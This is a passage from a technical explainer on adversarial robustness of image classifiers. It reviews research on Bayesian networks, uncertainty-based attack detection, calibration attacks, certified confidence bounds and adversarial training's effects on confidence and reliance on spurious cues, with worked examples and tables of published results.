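In the earlier example of duplicate cues, cue b copied cue a throughout training, and both were right 95% of the time. Suppose the true label is +1 and the posterior contains only two networks, one relying entirely on a and the other entirely on b.

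| Input | Network using a: probability of +1 | Network using b: probability of +1 | Average | Total entropy | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Attacker reverses b | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Attacker reverses both | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

If an attacker reverses one cue, the networks' predictions differ, which reveals the attack because their predictions matched on every training example. The networks all give the same wrong answer with 95% confidence when the attacker reverses both cues.

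A correction can remove this protection if it penalises feature a so heavily that only the network using feature b remains. No other network is then left to give a different prediction when an attacker reverses b, so the displacement argument can apply to Bayesian networks too.

The same mechanism might make it possible to detect attacks in general. Training makes the sampled networks agree near the training data, but they can differ elsewhere. If attacks push inputs away from the training data, disagreement should rise.

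### Gal and Smith's conditions for an idealised network

Gal and Smith (2018) turned this idea into a theorem in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. They count an input as adversarial only if the network is confident about it and either the input is far from the training data or a small change has turned one confident answer into another. A wrong answer at 60% confidence does not count, so the theorem concerns systems that can abstain and does not guarantee robust accuracy.

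With two classes and a confidence threshold of 90%, the proof goes as follows:

1. Every network in the posterior fits the training data perfectly, so the average prediction for each training image is 0% or 100%.
2. The average prediction changes continuously with the input, so each training image has a ball around it in which confidence in its label stays above 90%.
3. Outside all of these balls, disagreement is assumed to exceed 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90% prediction. Total entropy is at least as large as disagreement, so confidence there must be below 90%.

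Every input therefore gets either the label of a nearby training image or a prediction with low confidence. The proof depends mainly on the assumption about disagreement, which is close to the conclusion itself. Gal and Smith point out that they have not proved that such a network exists. The proof also assumes that a training image's label is correct throughout the ball around it.

A network could satisfy this assumption by being confident only on images almost identical to its training images, which would make it useless. Gal and Smith therefore also require an architecture that gives the same output after any transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a digit slightly. The network is then as confident on every transformed version of a training image as it is on the original.

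They illustrate this with a dataset of points on two concentric spheres, where each point's label is the sphere it lies on. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million such points and still found adversarial examples on the spheres. A network that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere. A Bayesian network that doesn't ignore rotation would make no confident errors on the spheres but would decline to classify most of their points.

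Real datasets and models depart from each assumption. Datasets contain ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, though Gal and Smith say they can adapt the proof to these. Nobody can list every transformation that preserves the label of a photograph. With some architectures, disagreement may grow too slowly away from the data, or not at all.

### Early experiments with uncertain networks

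Gal and Smith tested the idea on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4, from a model that let them calculate each image's probability. In an HMC network, disagreement was higher for less probable images. They then attacked this network and an ordinary one, and compared the attack with random noise of the same size. The limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

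| Limit | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise | Average entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |

At the larger limit, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost certain, while the HMC network was usually right and much less certain. At the smaller limit, the two had nearly the same entropy, so entropy alone would not have distinguished them. The HMC network was also more sensitive to random noise. Each step of the attack used a newly drawn network instead of the average prediction, so a better attack might have succeeded more often.

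Dropout did worse than HMC. Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the training data where a dropout network had almost no uncertainty. Their search, which didn't use gradients, generated only 15 nonsense images, and 76% of them got a confidence above 90%. Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, disagreement separated attacked images from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.63 for one dropout network and 0.77 for an ensemble of five.

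### Input gradients that cancel on average

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to expect robustness, based on a theorem about the gradients that most attacks follow.

Real images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. As a simple example, suppose a network's log-odds are 3x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Training doesn't constrain w₂, so if the posterior contains a network with w₂ = 5, it also contains an equally probable one with w₂ = −5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both networks are 95% confident in the right answer.

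An attacker who knew which network would answer could choose the sign of x₂ accordingly. When the two networks are averaged, their gradients along x₂ cancel because they are equal and opposite. If the attacker raises x₂ to 1 anyway, the networks' probabilities become 99.97% and 12%, which average 56%. The answer is still right, and the lower confidence indicates that something is unusual, which is the behaviour the hedging argument depends on.

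Bortolussi and colleagues generalise this in three steps. First, if a network has zero loss everywhere on the surface formed by the real data, its loss has no slope along that surface, so a gradient attack can only push inputs off it. Second, for any slope off the surface, there is an infinitely wide network with that slope and another with the opposite slope, and both give identical outputs on the surface. Third, these slopes average to zero in a very wide Bayesian network with a normal prior on its weights.

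The last step uses the fact that such a network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction is a weighted sum over the training inputs. In one simple case, with weights cₙ and a smooth function g,

average prediction at x = Σₙ cₙ × g(x · xₙ)

slope in direction v = Σₙ cₙ × g′(x · xₙ) × (v · xₙ)

If the data lie on a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, then v · xₙ = 0 for every training input, so the slope is zero for any amount of data. But ample data matters for the slope along the surface, because the network needs almost no loss there.

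| Assumption | Practice |
|---|---|
| The network is infinitely wide | On a synthetic problem, the average slope off the data fell from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512 |
| The average uses the exact posterior | Large networks need approximations, which often understate uncertainty |
| The data lie on a flat subspace | Images probably lie on a curved surface, so cancellation is at best approximate |
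| Loss is near zero on all real data | The HMC networks under attack misclassified 9% of digits and 17% of clothing images |
| The attacker follows gradients | Other attacks are possible |

The theorem also applies only to unaltered inputs. Once an attack moves an input off the surface, the slope may no longer be zero. Even a tiny slope can be enough for attacks that use only its sign.

The theorem offers little protection against an attacker who swaps whole cues. A picture of a cow beside a sedan lies on the data surface, because some of the training pictures in UrbanCars show this combination. The theorem also assumes near-zero loss, which means that the network already classifies such pictures correctly. It therefore assumes that the problem of spurious cues has already been solved.

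Bortolussi and colleagues attacked networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They changed each pixel by at most 0.1 for digits and 0.05 for clothing. The table shows how often a many-step gradient attack failed.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: attack failed | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
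| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

On both datasets, the least accurate network was the hardest to fool, as expected from the hedging argument. An attack that estimated gradients from the network's outputs was also less effective against the Bayesian networks.

### *Attacking Bayes*

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian networks with stronger attacks and reached the opposite conclusion. The networks used HMC, dropout and two forms of variational inference, an older one that approximates the distribution of the weights and a newer one that approximates the distribution of the functions the network computes.

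The attacker knew the whole model, including its posterior. The attack took 40 steps, and at each step it drew 10 networks from the posterior to estimate the gradient of the average prediction's loss. It could change each pixel by at most 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for clothing and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which are all standard limits. The networks had four layers for digits and clothing, and 18 for CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

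| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.3% → 6.7% | not tested |
| Dropout | 99.4% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 5.4% | 94.1% → 4.2% |
| Variational, over weights | 99.2% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 94.8% → 5.3% |
| Variational, over functions | 99.3% → 0.6% | 92.6% → 5.5% | 93.5% → 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% → 1.1% | 92.3% → 8.0% | 93.5% → 4.7% |

None of the Bayesian networks was clearly more robust than the ordinary one. This was also true in further tests with smaller limits, where robust accuracy depended heavily on random seeds and training settings.

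A Bayesian network could still be useful if its uncertainty showed which answers not to trust. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked images, rejected those the network was most uncertain about, and measured accuracy on the rest. They averaged the results over every rejection rate from 0% to 99%, which gives a score of 50% when images are rejected at random.

The reported best and worst possible scores of 87.5% and 12.5% come from treating the accuracy curve as a straight line up to a rejection rate of 50%, but the true curve bends. If a perfect detector rejects a share r of the images, all of them attacked, its accuracy on the rest is 0.5 / (1 − r). Averaging this gives a maximum of about 85%, and the same calculation for the worst detector gives a minimum of about 15%.

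The table gives scores for two attacks. The first is designed only to cause errors, while the second uses 40 steps to cause an error and another 40 to lower the network's uncertainty.

| Method | Digits: error only | Digits: error and low uncertainty | Clothing: error only | Clothing: error and low uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
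| Variational, over weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Variational, over functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 30.9% | 24.2% |

Most scores are far below 50%, so the networks were less uncertain about attacked images than about unaltered ones. Rejecting the most uncertain images mainly removed correct answers. HMC on digits was the exception, because its uncertainty still carried some information even when the attack targeted it. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe all the methods as failing.

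The attack that only tries to cause errors works this well because log loss keeps growing after the answer flips, so the attack continues until the network is nearly certain of a wrong answer. A one-step attack stops earlier, and detection scores against it ranged from 62% to 89%. Earlier researchers who used only one-step attacks could easily have concluded that uncertainty exposes adversarial inputs.

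These tests used total entropy, which includes noise, instead of disagreement alone. Feng and colleagues report that they found no advantage in using disagreement.

Their third task was to recognise images of an entirely different kind from the training data, a common use of Bayesian networks. A network trained on digits has no right answer for a picture of a shoe, so it should reject the picture. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on a mixture of digits and clothing, close to the maximum. When the researchers altered the clothing images to lower the network's uncertainty, HMC's score fell to 47.2% and the other methods' scores to between 15.5% and 20.0%. On CIFAR-10 mixed with photographs of house numbers, all three methods tested fell to about 15.3% under attack. At that score, the networks rejected almost every picture they could have classified before rejecting any house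 number.

The HMC results come from a network with only about 100,000 weights, because larger ones would have needed a supercomputer. They don't show how a large network with a near-exact posterior would behave.

### Errors in earlier evaluations

Feng and colleagues also re-examined four earlier papers whose code was public, and found mistakes that weakened the attacks in all of them.

The most common mistake was to apply the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically. A Bayesian network already outputs probabilities, because it has to average them. Applying softmax again turns a probability of 100% in a ten-class task into 23%, and it distorts the gradient that the attack follows.

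Another mistake was to average the gradients of the individual networks' losses. The attack should instead use the loss of the average prediction, because that prediction determines the answer. Suppose two networks each start with high confidence in the right answer, and the attacker can make one of two changes:

| Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average probability | Average of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
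| A | 2% | 99% | 50.5% | 1.96 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.92 |

An attack on the average of the losses prefers change A, which leaves the answer right. Change B would have flipped it.

Both mistakes affected the published results of Carbone and colleagues' 2020 paper, an earlier version of the work by Bortolussi and colleagues. The networks' raw scores were also so large that many gradients rounded to zero, which is the same kind of gradient masking that had undermined defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while constructing the attacks, then tested the attacked digits on the original networks.

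| Network | Clean accuracy | One-step attack: published | One-step attack: corrected | 40-step attack: published | 40-step attack: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

In the published results, the 40-step attack did slightly worse than the one-step attack, which Athalye and colleagues had listed as a warning sign of gradient masking. The corrected attack used a limit of 0.3 per pixel, so its results do not show how much of the 86.4% that Bortolussi and colleagues reported at a limit of 0.1 would remain. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the experiments, though not the theorem itself, because real networks have gradients that an attack can use.

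Another 2018 paper by Smith and Gal reported that disagreement in a dropout network helped to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues found that the code processed unaltered, attacked and noisy images in separate batches and adjusted the network to each batch's statistics, so the network could have used those statistics to tell the groups apart. The code also clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1, although their pixels ran from 0 to 255. This made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. With these mistakes corrected, detection was no better than chance.

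In the remaining paper, Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. They tested it with an attack that used a single randomly drawn network and an unusually large step size. At a limit of 0.16, accuracy under a 15-step attack was 11.4% in the original test and 4.2% after correction.

Theory also suggests that detecting adversarial inputs is no easier than classifying them correctly. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Tramèr (2022) that anyone with a reliable detector could use it to build a robust classifier, though doing so would take an impractical amount of computation. Claims that a detector is reliable therefore deserve as much scepticism as claims that a classifier is robust.

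### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker may have reason to leave the answer alone. Someone who wants to overload a human review team could make a system unsure of correct answers, and someone who has found an input that the system gets wrong could raise its confidence so that the error gets through. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study attacks of this kind on ordinary image classifiers. They require the predicted class to stay the same and define four types:

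- An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 100%.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack moves each input towards a randomly chosen confidence.

The maximum miscalibration attack requires the attacker to know the right answers. If a classifier with K classes is right on a share q of inputs, the attack can at most bring confidence in right answers down to 1/K and confidence in wrong answers up to 100%. The resulting calibration error is

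ECE = q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a set of German traffic signs. The attacks did not change the network's accuracy, which was 88.1% on CIFAR-100 and 97.2% on the traffic signs. The attacker could see only the network's output probabilities.

| Attack | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: average confidence | Traffic signs: ECE | Traffic signs: average confidence |
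|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.019 | 98.0% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.396 | 59.1% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.029 | 99.8% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.419 | 59.7% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.399 | 59.9% |

With an average confidence of 46.5%, at most 52% of the CIFAR-100 images can reach a 90% threshold, so a system with that threshold would refuse at least 48% of them. Half of the underconfidence attacks needed no more than about 43 queries to the network.

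ECE is a poor measure of the overconfidence attack's effect on a system that abstains. It makes the attack look almost harmless by comparison, and it even fell slightly on a third dataset, because that network had been underconfident. But average confidence on CIFAR-100 was 99.6%, so at most about 5% of answers can have been below the 90% threshold. The network was wrong on 11.9% of images, so more than half of its errors must have passed the threshold.

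Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started at about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. This is partly because reaching 99% requires a larger change in the margin. In a two-class model, the log-odds change by 0.81 between 90% and 80%, and by 2.40 between 90% and 99%.

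Obadinma and colleagues also tested three existing detectors of adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-100, the detectors' AUC was between 90% and 100% against an ordinary query-based attack, between 54% and 90% against the underconfidence version, and between 52% and 78% against the overconfidence version. Detection was much better in some other cases, such as the gradient-based underconfidence attack on traffic signs, where the AUC was between 89% and 95%.

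Averaging different networks gave only partial protection. Underconfidence attacks built against a vision transformer, whose design differs from ResNet's, also lowered the confidence of an ensemble that averaged the two. Its average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7% when the attack used gradients. The ECE afterwards was only 0.048 because accuracy fell too. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen to 68.5% or less. The attack was designed to preserve the transformer's answers, not the ensemble's, so it could change the ensemble's, and evidently changed many of them.

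Compression scaling, one of the defences that Obadinma and colleagues propose, moves low confidence scores into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. This can undo much of an underconfidence attack, but it also raises confidence in answers for which low confidence was justified. A developer who relies on abstention would therefore lose some of the information used to decide when the model should abstain.

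### Certified limits on confidence

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the limits can change a model's output by more than a given amount. The earlier bound on sensitivity gives a simple certificate, because an attack of size ε can change the log-odds of a model with sensitivity L by at most L × ε. If L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the log-odds can change by at most 1, so an input with log-odds of 4 stays between 3 and 5, and the model's confidence stays between 95.3% and 99.3%.

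A developer could use such a bound to protect an abstention threshold. Suppose the system should refuse every input whose unaltered confidence is below 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. An attack that raises log-odds by at most 1 can bring these inputs to at most 3.20, or 96.1% confidence. Setting the threshold at 96.1% blocks every such attack on these inputs, but the system will also refuse unaltered inputs between 90% and 96.1%.

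Deep networks usually need an added technique to get a useful bound. One such technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the outputs, which limits how fast the average can change as the input changes. Obadinma and colleagues applied a version by Kumar and colleagues (2020) that certifies a lower limit on a smoothed classifier's average confidence. The certified limits for images altered by underconfidence or overconfidence attacks did not differ significantly from those for the original images, although the smoothed classifier's accuracy was affected. Obadinma and colleagues also cite Emde and colleagues (2023), who bound the worst calibration error an attacker could cause across a set of inputs. According to Feng and colleagues, certified guarantees of robustness apply only to much smaller changes than those in standard tests.

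## How adversarial training changes confidence and reliance on cues

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, and the only two that did not rely on gradient masking were forms of adversarial training. Networks trained this way are harder to fool, but they also tend to be less accurate and less confident. The hedging argument predicts this combination, so these networks look like good evidence for it. Adversarial training can also make a network rely more on spurious cues.

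### Why the training lowers confidence

Adversarial training uses the min-max objective introduced earlier, which minimises the worst loss an attacker could cause within a limit ε. For each batch of training images, the developer first runs an attack to search for the changes that increase the loss most. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. The developer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.

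In a two-class linear model, the worst change has an exact solution. If z is the log-odds of the correct answer and L is the model's sensitivity, the attack lowers z by ε × L, so the worst-case log loss is

ln(1 + exp(−(z − ε × L)))

As shown earlier, an attack doesn't change the answer if z is larger than ε × L, and changing the temperature doesn't affect this. But when an attack succeeds, lower confidence makes the loss smaller, so training tends to lower confidence as long as many attacks still succeed.

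*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* derives a related effect for noisy labels. Suppose the label at some input is A with probability z (now a probability, not log-odds), and an attacker can always move the model's output by β towards the wrong label. If the model gives A a probability of α before the attack, its expected loss is

−z × ln(α − β) − (1 − z) × ln(1 − α − β)

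This is lowest at

α = z − β × (2z − 1)

If A is right 95% of the time and the attacker can move the output by 10 percentage points (β), the best α is 86%, which makes the model underconfident by 9 points on unaltered inputs. The derivation treats β as fixed, although adversarial training also optimizes for a smaller β. If β fell to zero, the best α would be 95%.

### Confidence in 71 robust networks

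*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures, mainly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The adversarially trained networks came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers.

On unaltered images, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, while the robust ones were generally less confident in both. Under a PGD attack, the ordinary networks were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

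Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence in wrong answers, not as average confidence minus accuracy. A network can do well by their definition and still be poorly calibrated, for example because it is underconfident. They note that the robust networks were not always better calibrated on unaltered images. (They also report an average calibration error of 0.67 for ordinary networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. By the usual formula, networks that are confident and mostly right would have a far lower error.)

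Their AUC figures are easier to interpret. These measure how well a network's confidence separates unaltered images it classified correctly from attacked images it got wrong.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: robust | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-100: robust | CIFAR-100: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Squares | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Under PGD, confidence was almost useless for detecting errors in ordinary networks but useful in robust ones. The Squares attack makes random changes without using gradients and stops when the network's answer changes. This probably leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where confidence is low, which would explain why confidence was much better at detecting ordinary networks' errors under this attack. Unlike one of the attacks on Bayesian networks, neither attack was designed to get errors past a confidence threshold.

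Adversarial training does not guarantee that confidence will be informative. Grabinski and colleagues compared 18-layer networks that shrink the image between layers in different ways. Among the adversarially trained networks, the AUC under PGD ranged from 0.64 to 0.98. The network with the highest AUC used a method that Grabinski and others had developed.

Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that within a single network, inputs that are easy to attack are also more likely to have poorly calibrated predictions. This may be because the network is very sensitive around such inputs, so its confidence can be high even close to the decision boundary. They softened the training labels more for inputs that were easier to attack, which improved calibration, including on data that differed from the training set. This is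 evidence that information about robustness can improve calibration, but it doesn't show that softer labels make these inputs harder to attack.

### Whether low confidence makes a network robust

Adversarial training can raise robustness while lowering accuracy and confidence. RobustBench networks may therefore combine high robustness with low accuracy and low confidence, even if low confidence does not help them resist attacks.

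Four networks in the study by Grabinski and colleagues help to test whether low confidence protects against adversarial input. All four had much lower confidence than the other networks in the study. They came from two unusual designs, one that rescales its internal features and weights and one that combines three pretrained networks. Each design had one version with adversarial training and one without, and only the adversarially trained versions were robust.

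Two models can have the same accuracy and confidence but very different robustness, as an invented example shows. Suppose one strong cue matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak cues is a number that averages 0.2 when the label is +1 and −0.2 when it is −1, with a standard deviation of 1. All the cues are independent given the label. The attacker can't change the strong cue but can change every weak cue by up to 0.4, enough to make each one point to the wrong label on average.

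| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on all cues | 99.2% | 99.2% | 10% |
| The same model at a higher temperature | 99.2% | 95% | 10% |
| Adversarial training | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary training on 68 weak cues | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Adversarial training gives the weak cues no weight, because they do more harm than good once the attacker has changed them. The resulting model is less accurate, less confident and much more robust than the original. The model with 68 weak cues has the same accuracy and average confidence as the adversarially trained model but is even easier to fool than the original, so a developer can't tell from those two figures which of the two models is robust.

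### The cost in accuracy

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness grows as developers train against larger changes to images. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) lists the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on unaltered ImageNet photographs. In the table, the limit is the largest change the attacker could make to any pixel during training.

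| Training limit | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

The largest network lost 16 points at the highest limit, compared with 28 for the smallest. Some of the drop may therefore come from limited capacity.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports results for several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255. The networks were tested with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. The best network correctly classified 84.5% of unaltered images and 54.1% of attacked ones. The ordinary network that Feng and colleagues attacked was about 9 points more accurate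 on unaltered images, but it got almost every attacked image wrong.

However, lower accuracy on unaltered images does not reliably come with greater robustness. Of the six existing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, the least accurate on unaltered images scored 82.7% on those images and 51.9% under attack, while the most accurate scored 85.8% and 52.1%.

### Lowering confidence only on altered inputs

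Some methods try to reduce confidence on altered inputs while keeping it high on ordinary ones. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, propose RCAD, which stands for reducing confidence along adversarial directions. For each training example, it takes one large step in the direction that increases the loss:

x̃ = x − α × gradient of ln p(y | x)

It then trains the network to predict the right label for x and to be uncertain about x̃:

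maximise the average of [ ln p(y | x) + λ × entropy of the prediction at x̃ ]

RCAD uses a step size α about ten times as large as in ordinary adversarial training, so the perturbed image x̃ no longer resembles the original. RCAD pushes the model's prediction for x̃ towards equal probabilities for all classes, rather than towards the original label as adversarial training would.

Setlur and colleagues added RCAD, which trains a network to make less confident predictions far from its training data, to four standard training methods on six image datasets. Accuracy on unaltered test images improved in 22 of the 24 combinations, typically by 1 to 3 percentage points, with larger gains when training data were scarce. Lower confidence therefore need not come from a loss of accuracy.

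Setlur and colleagues explain the gain in a linear model where one feature predicts the label and many noise features match some training labels only by chance. A large enough step cancels the useful feature's contribution to the prediction, so any confidence left at x̃ comes mostly from the noise. Increasing the prediction's entropy at x̃ therefore shrinks the weights on the noise features. They prove that these weights approach zero under certain conditions on the noise, step size and amount of data.

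In a simulation with 20 training examples, RCAD raised test accuracy from about 70% to 100%. But when the step used to alter the examples was very small, RCAD made the model rely more on noise than before. The useful feature still dominated the altered examples, so the penalty on confidence reduced the model's reliance on that feature rather than on noise.

Setlur and colleagues call the noise features spurious. But the background in UrbanCars predicts the label in training, so it would behave like the useful feature in their model, and the theorem gives no reason to expect RCAD to remove it.

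Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training in 2020, which lowers confidence on attacked images. Grabinski and colleagues describe its training target as full confidence on unaltered images and equal probabilities for all classes on attacked ones. A system that can abstain could then reject attacked images without having to classify them correctly.

This makes it easy for an attacker to force refusals, since a successful defence refuses the attacked image. It also requires a steep change in the output. In a two-class model, lowering confidence from 99% to 50% within the limit ε requires a sensitivity of at least 4.6 / ε. Ordinary adversarial training is meant to keep sensitivity low relative to the margin, so it better suits a system that must always answer.

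### Attacks on the uncertainty of robust networks

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, which appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2025, examines whether adversarial training also protects a network's uncertainty estimates. For each image, it defines the uncertainty span as the highest entropy an attacker can produce minus the lowest:

span = entropy after an underconfidence attack − entropy after an overconfidence attack

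The study covers 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, with 8,000 attacked images from each dataset. It also includes a network that labels each part of a photograph. The paper concludes from its theory and experiments that adversarial training makes uncertainty estimates harder to corrupt.

The theory is more convincing for underconfidence attacks than for overconfidence attacks. In a two-class problem, an attacker who can flip an answer can also stop at the decision boundary, where entropy is highest, so preventing flips also prevents the most extreme underconfidence attacks. For overconfidence attacks, the argument is that robust networks start with higher entropy, so an attacker has to lower it further to reach a given level. But temperature scaling also raises entropy, and it gives no real protection.

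Measuring the span has the same weakness. Suppose an attack can move a two-class model's log-odds anywhere between 1 and 7. The entropy then ranges from 0.84 bits down to 0.01, a span of 0.83 bits. At a temperature of 100, the log-odds range from 0.01 to 0.07, and the span is about 0.001 bits, but the attacker can still change the ranking of inputs by confidence just as much. Since adversarial training often lowers confidence, some of a robust network's smaller span could come from the scale of its log-odds alone. Comparing networks after recalibration would show how much of the apparent protection remains without that difference in scale.

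### When adversarial training increases reliance on spurious cues

Training against small input changes can make a model rely more on cues that such changes cannot easily disrupt, whether or not those cues are core. Moayeri and colleagues analyse this in a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features. The core features contain all the information about the target, so ordinary training with unlimited data gives the spurious features no weight.

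If the model's error on an example is e, an attack can increase its size from |e| to |e| + εL, where L is the sensitivity. When the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of |e| is about 0.80σ. Squaring and averaging gives the worst-case loss:

average of (|e| + εL)² = σ² + 1.60 × σ × εL + (εL)²

Using a spurious cue adds to σ but may reduce L. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the size of the attacker's change is measured. In an invented example, a core cue equals the target, and a spurious cue has a correlation of 0.95 with it. Both cues have a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.5. One model uses only the core cue, and the other averages the two cues.

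| What the attacker's limit measures | Core cue only: L | Core cue only: loss | Both cues: L | Both cues: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change across cues | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Euclidean distance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Largest change to any cue | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Largest change, with the spurious cue's values tripled | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

When the limit is on total change or Euclidean distance, the attacker has to divide the allowed change between more cues, so using the spurious cue lowers the loss. The spurious cue only adds error when the limit is on the largest change to any one cue, because the attacker can then alter both cues by the full amount. This no longer holds if the spurious cue has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight on it, so a change of a given size has less effect.

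Moayeri and colleagues reach the same three conclusions with two core and three spurious features. They also show that models using all the features degrade more than core-only models when the spurious correlations no longer hold. In their theory, they assume that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input and that training minimises the true average loss, not the loss on a finite sample.

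This result complicates the hedging argument, because spreading weight across cues made the malware detector harder to evade, but here it means using spurious cues that an ordinary model would ignore. The gain in robustness lasts only while those cues still match the target.

### Backgrounds in twenty robust networks

To test the theory on images, Moayeri and colleagues evaluated 20 adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Ten were trained against attacks limited by Euclidean distance from the original image, and ten against attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel. Each group of ten covered five attack strengths.

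One test used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes, and compared accuracy when an object appears on a background from its own class and on a random one. A second test compared accuracy on birds with matching and mismatched backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset, after each network's last layer had been retrained on images in which 95% of the backgrounds matched. The table shows how many robust networks lost more accuracy from a misleading background than the ordinary network of the same design.

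| Dataset | Euclidean limit | Limit on the largest change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The pattern fits the theory, and the accuracy gaps mostly grew as the training attacks became stronger. Random backgrounds cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained against the strongest Euclidean attack by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

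The comparison is harder to interpret because the robust ResNet-50 was less accurate overall, classifying 56% of ImageNet photographs correctly against 76% for the ordinary one. Moayeri and colleagues therefore also compared accuracy on two other datasets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the whole photograph, while ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell roughly in proportion to ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on ObjectNet fell by more, which suggests that the robust networks had particular trouble with broken correlations. However, ObjectNet also changes viewpoint and rotation, so reliance on backgrounds may not explain all of the difference.

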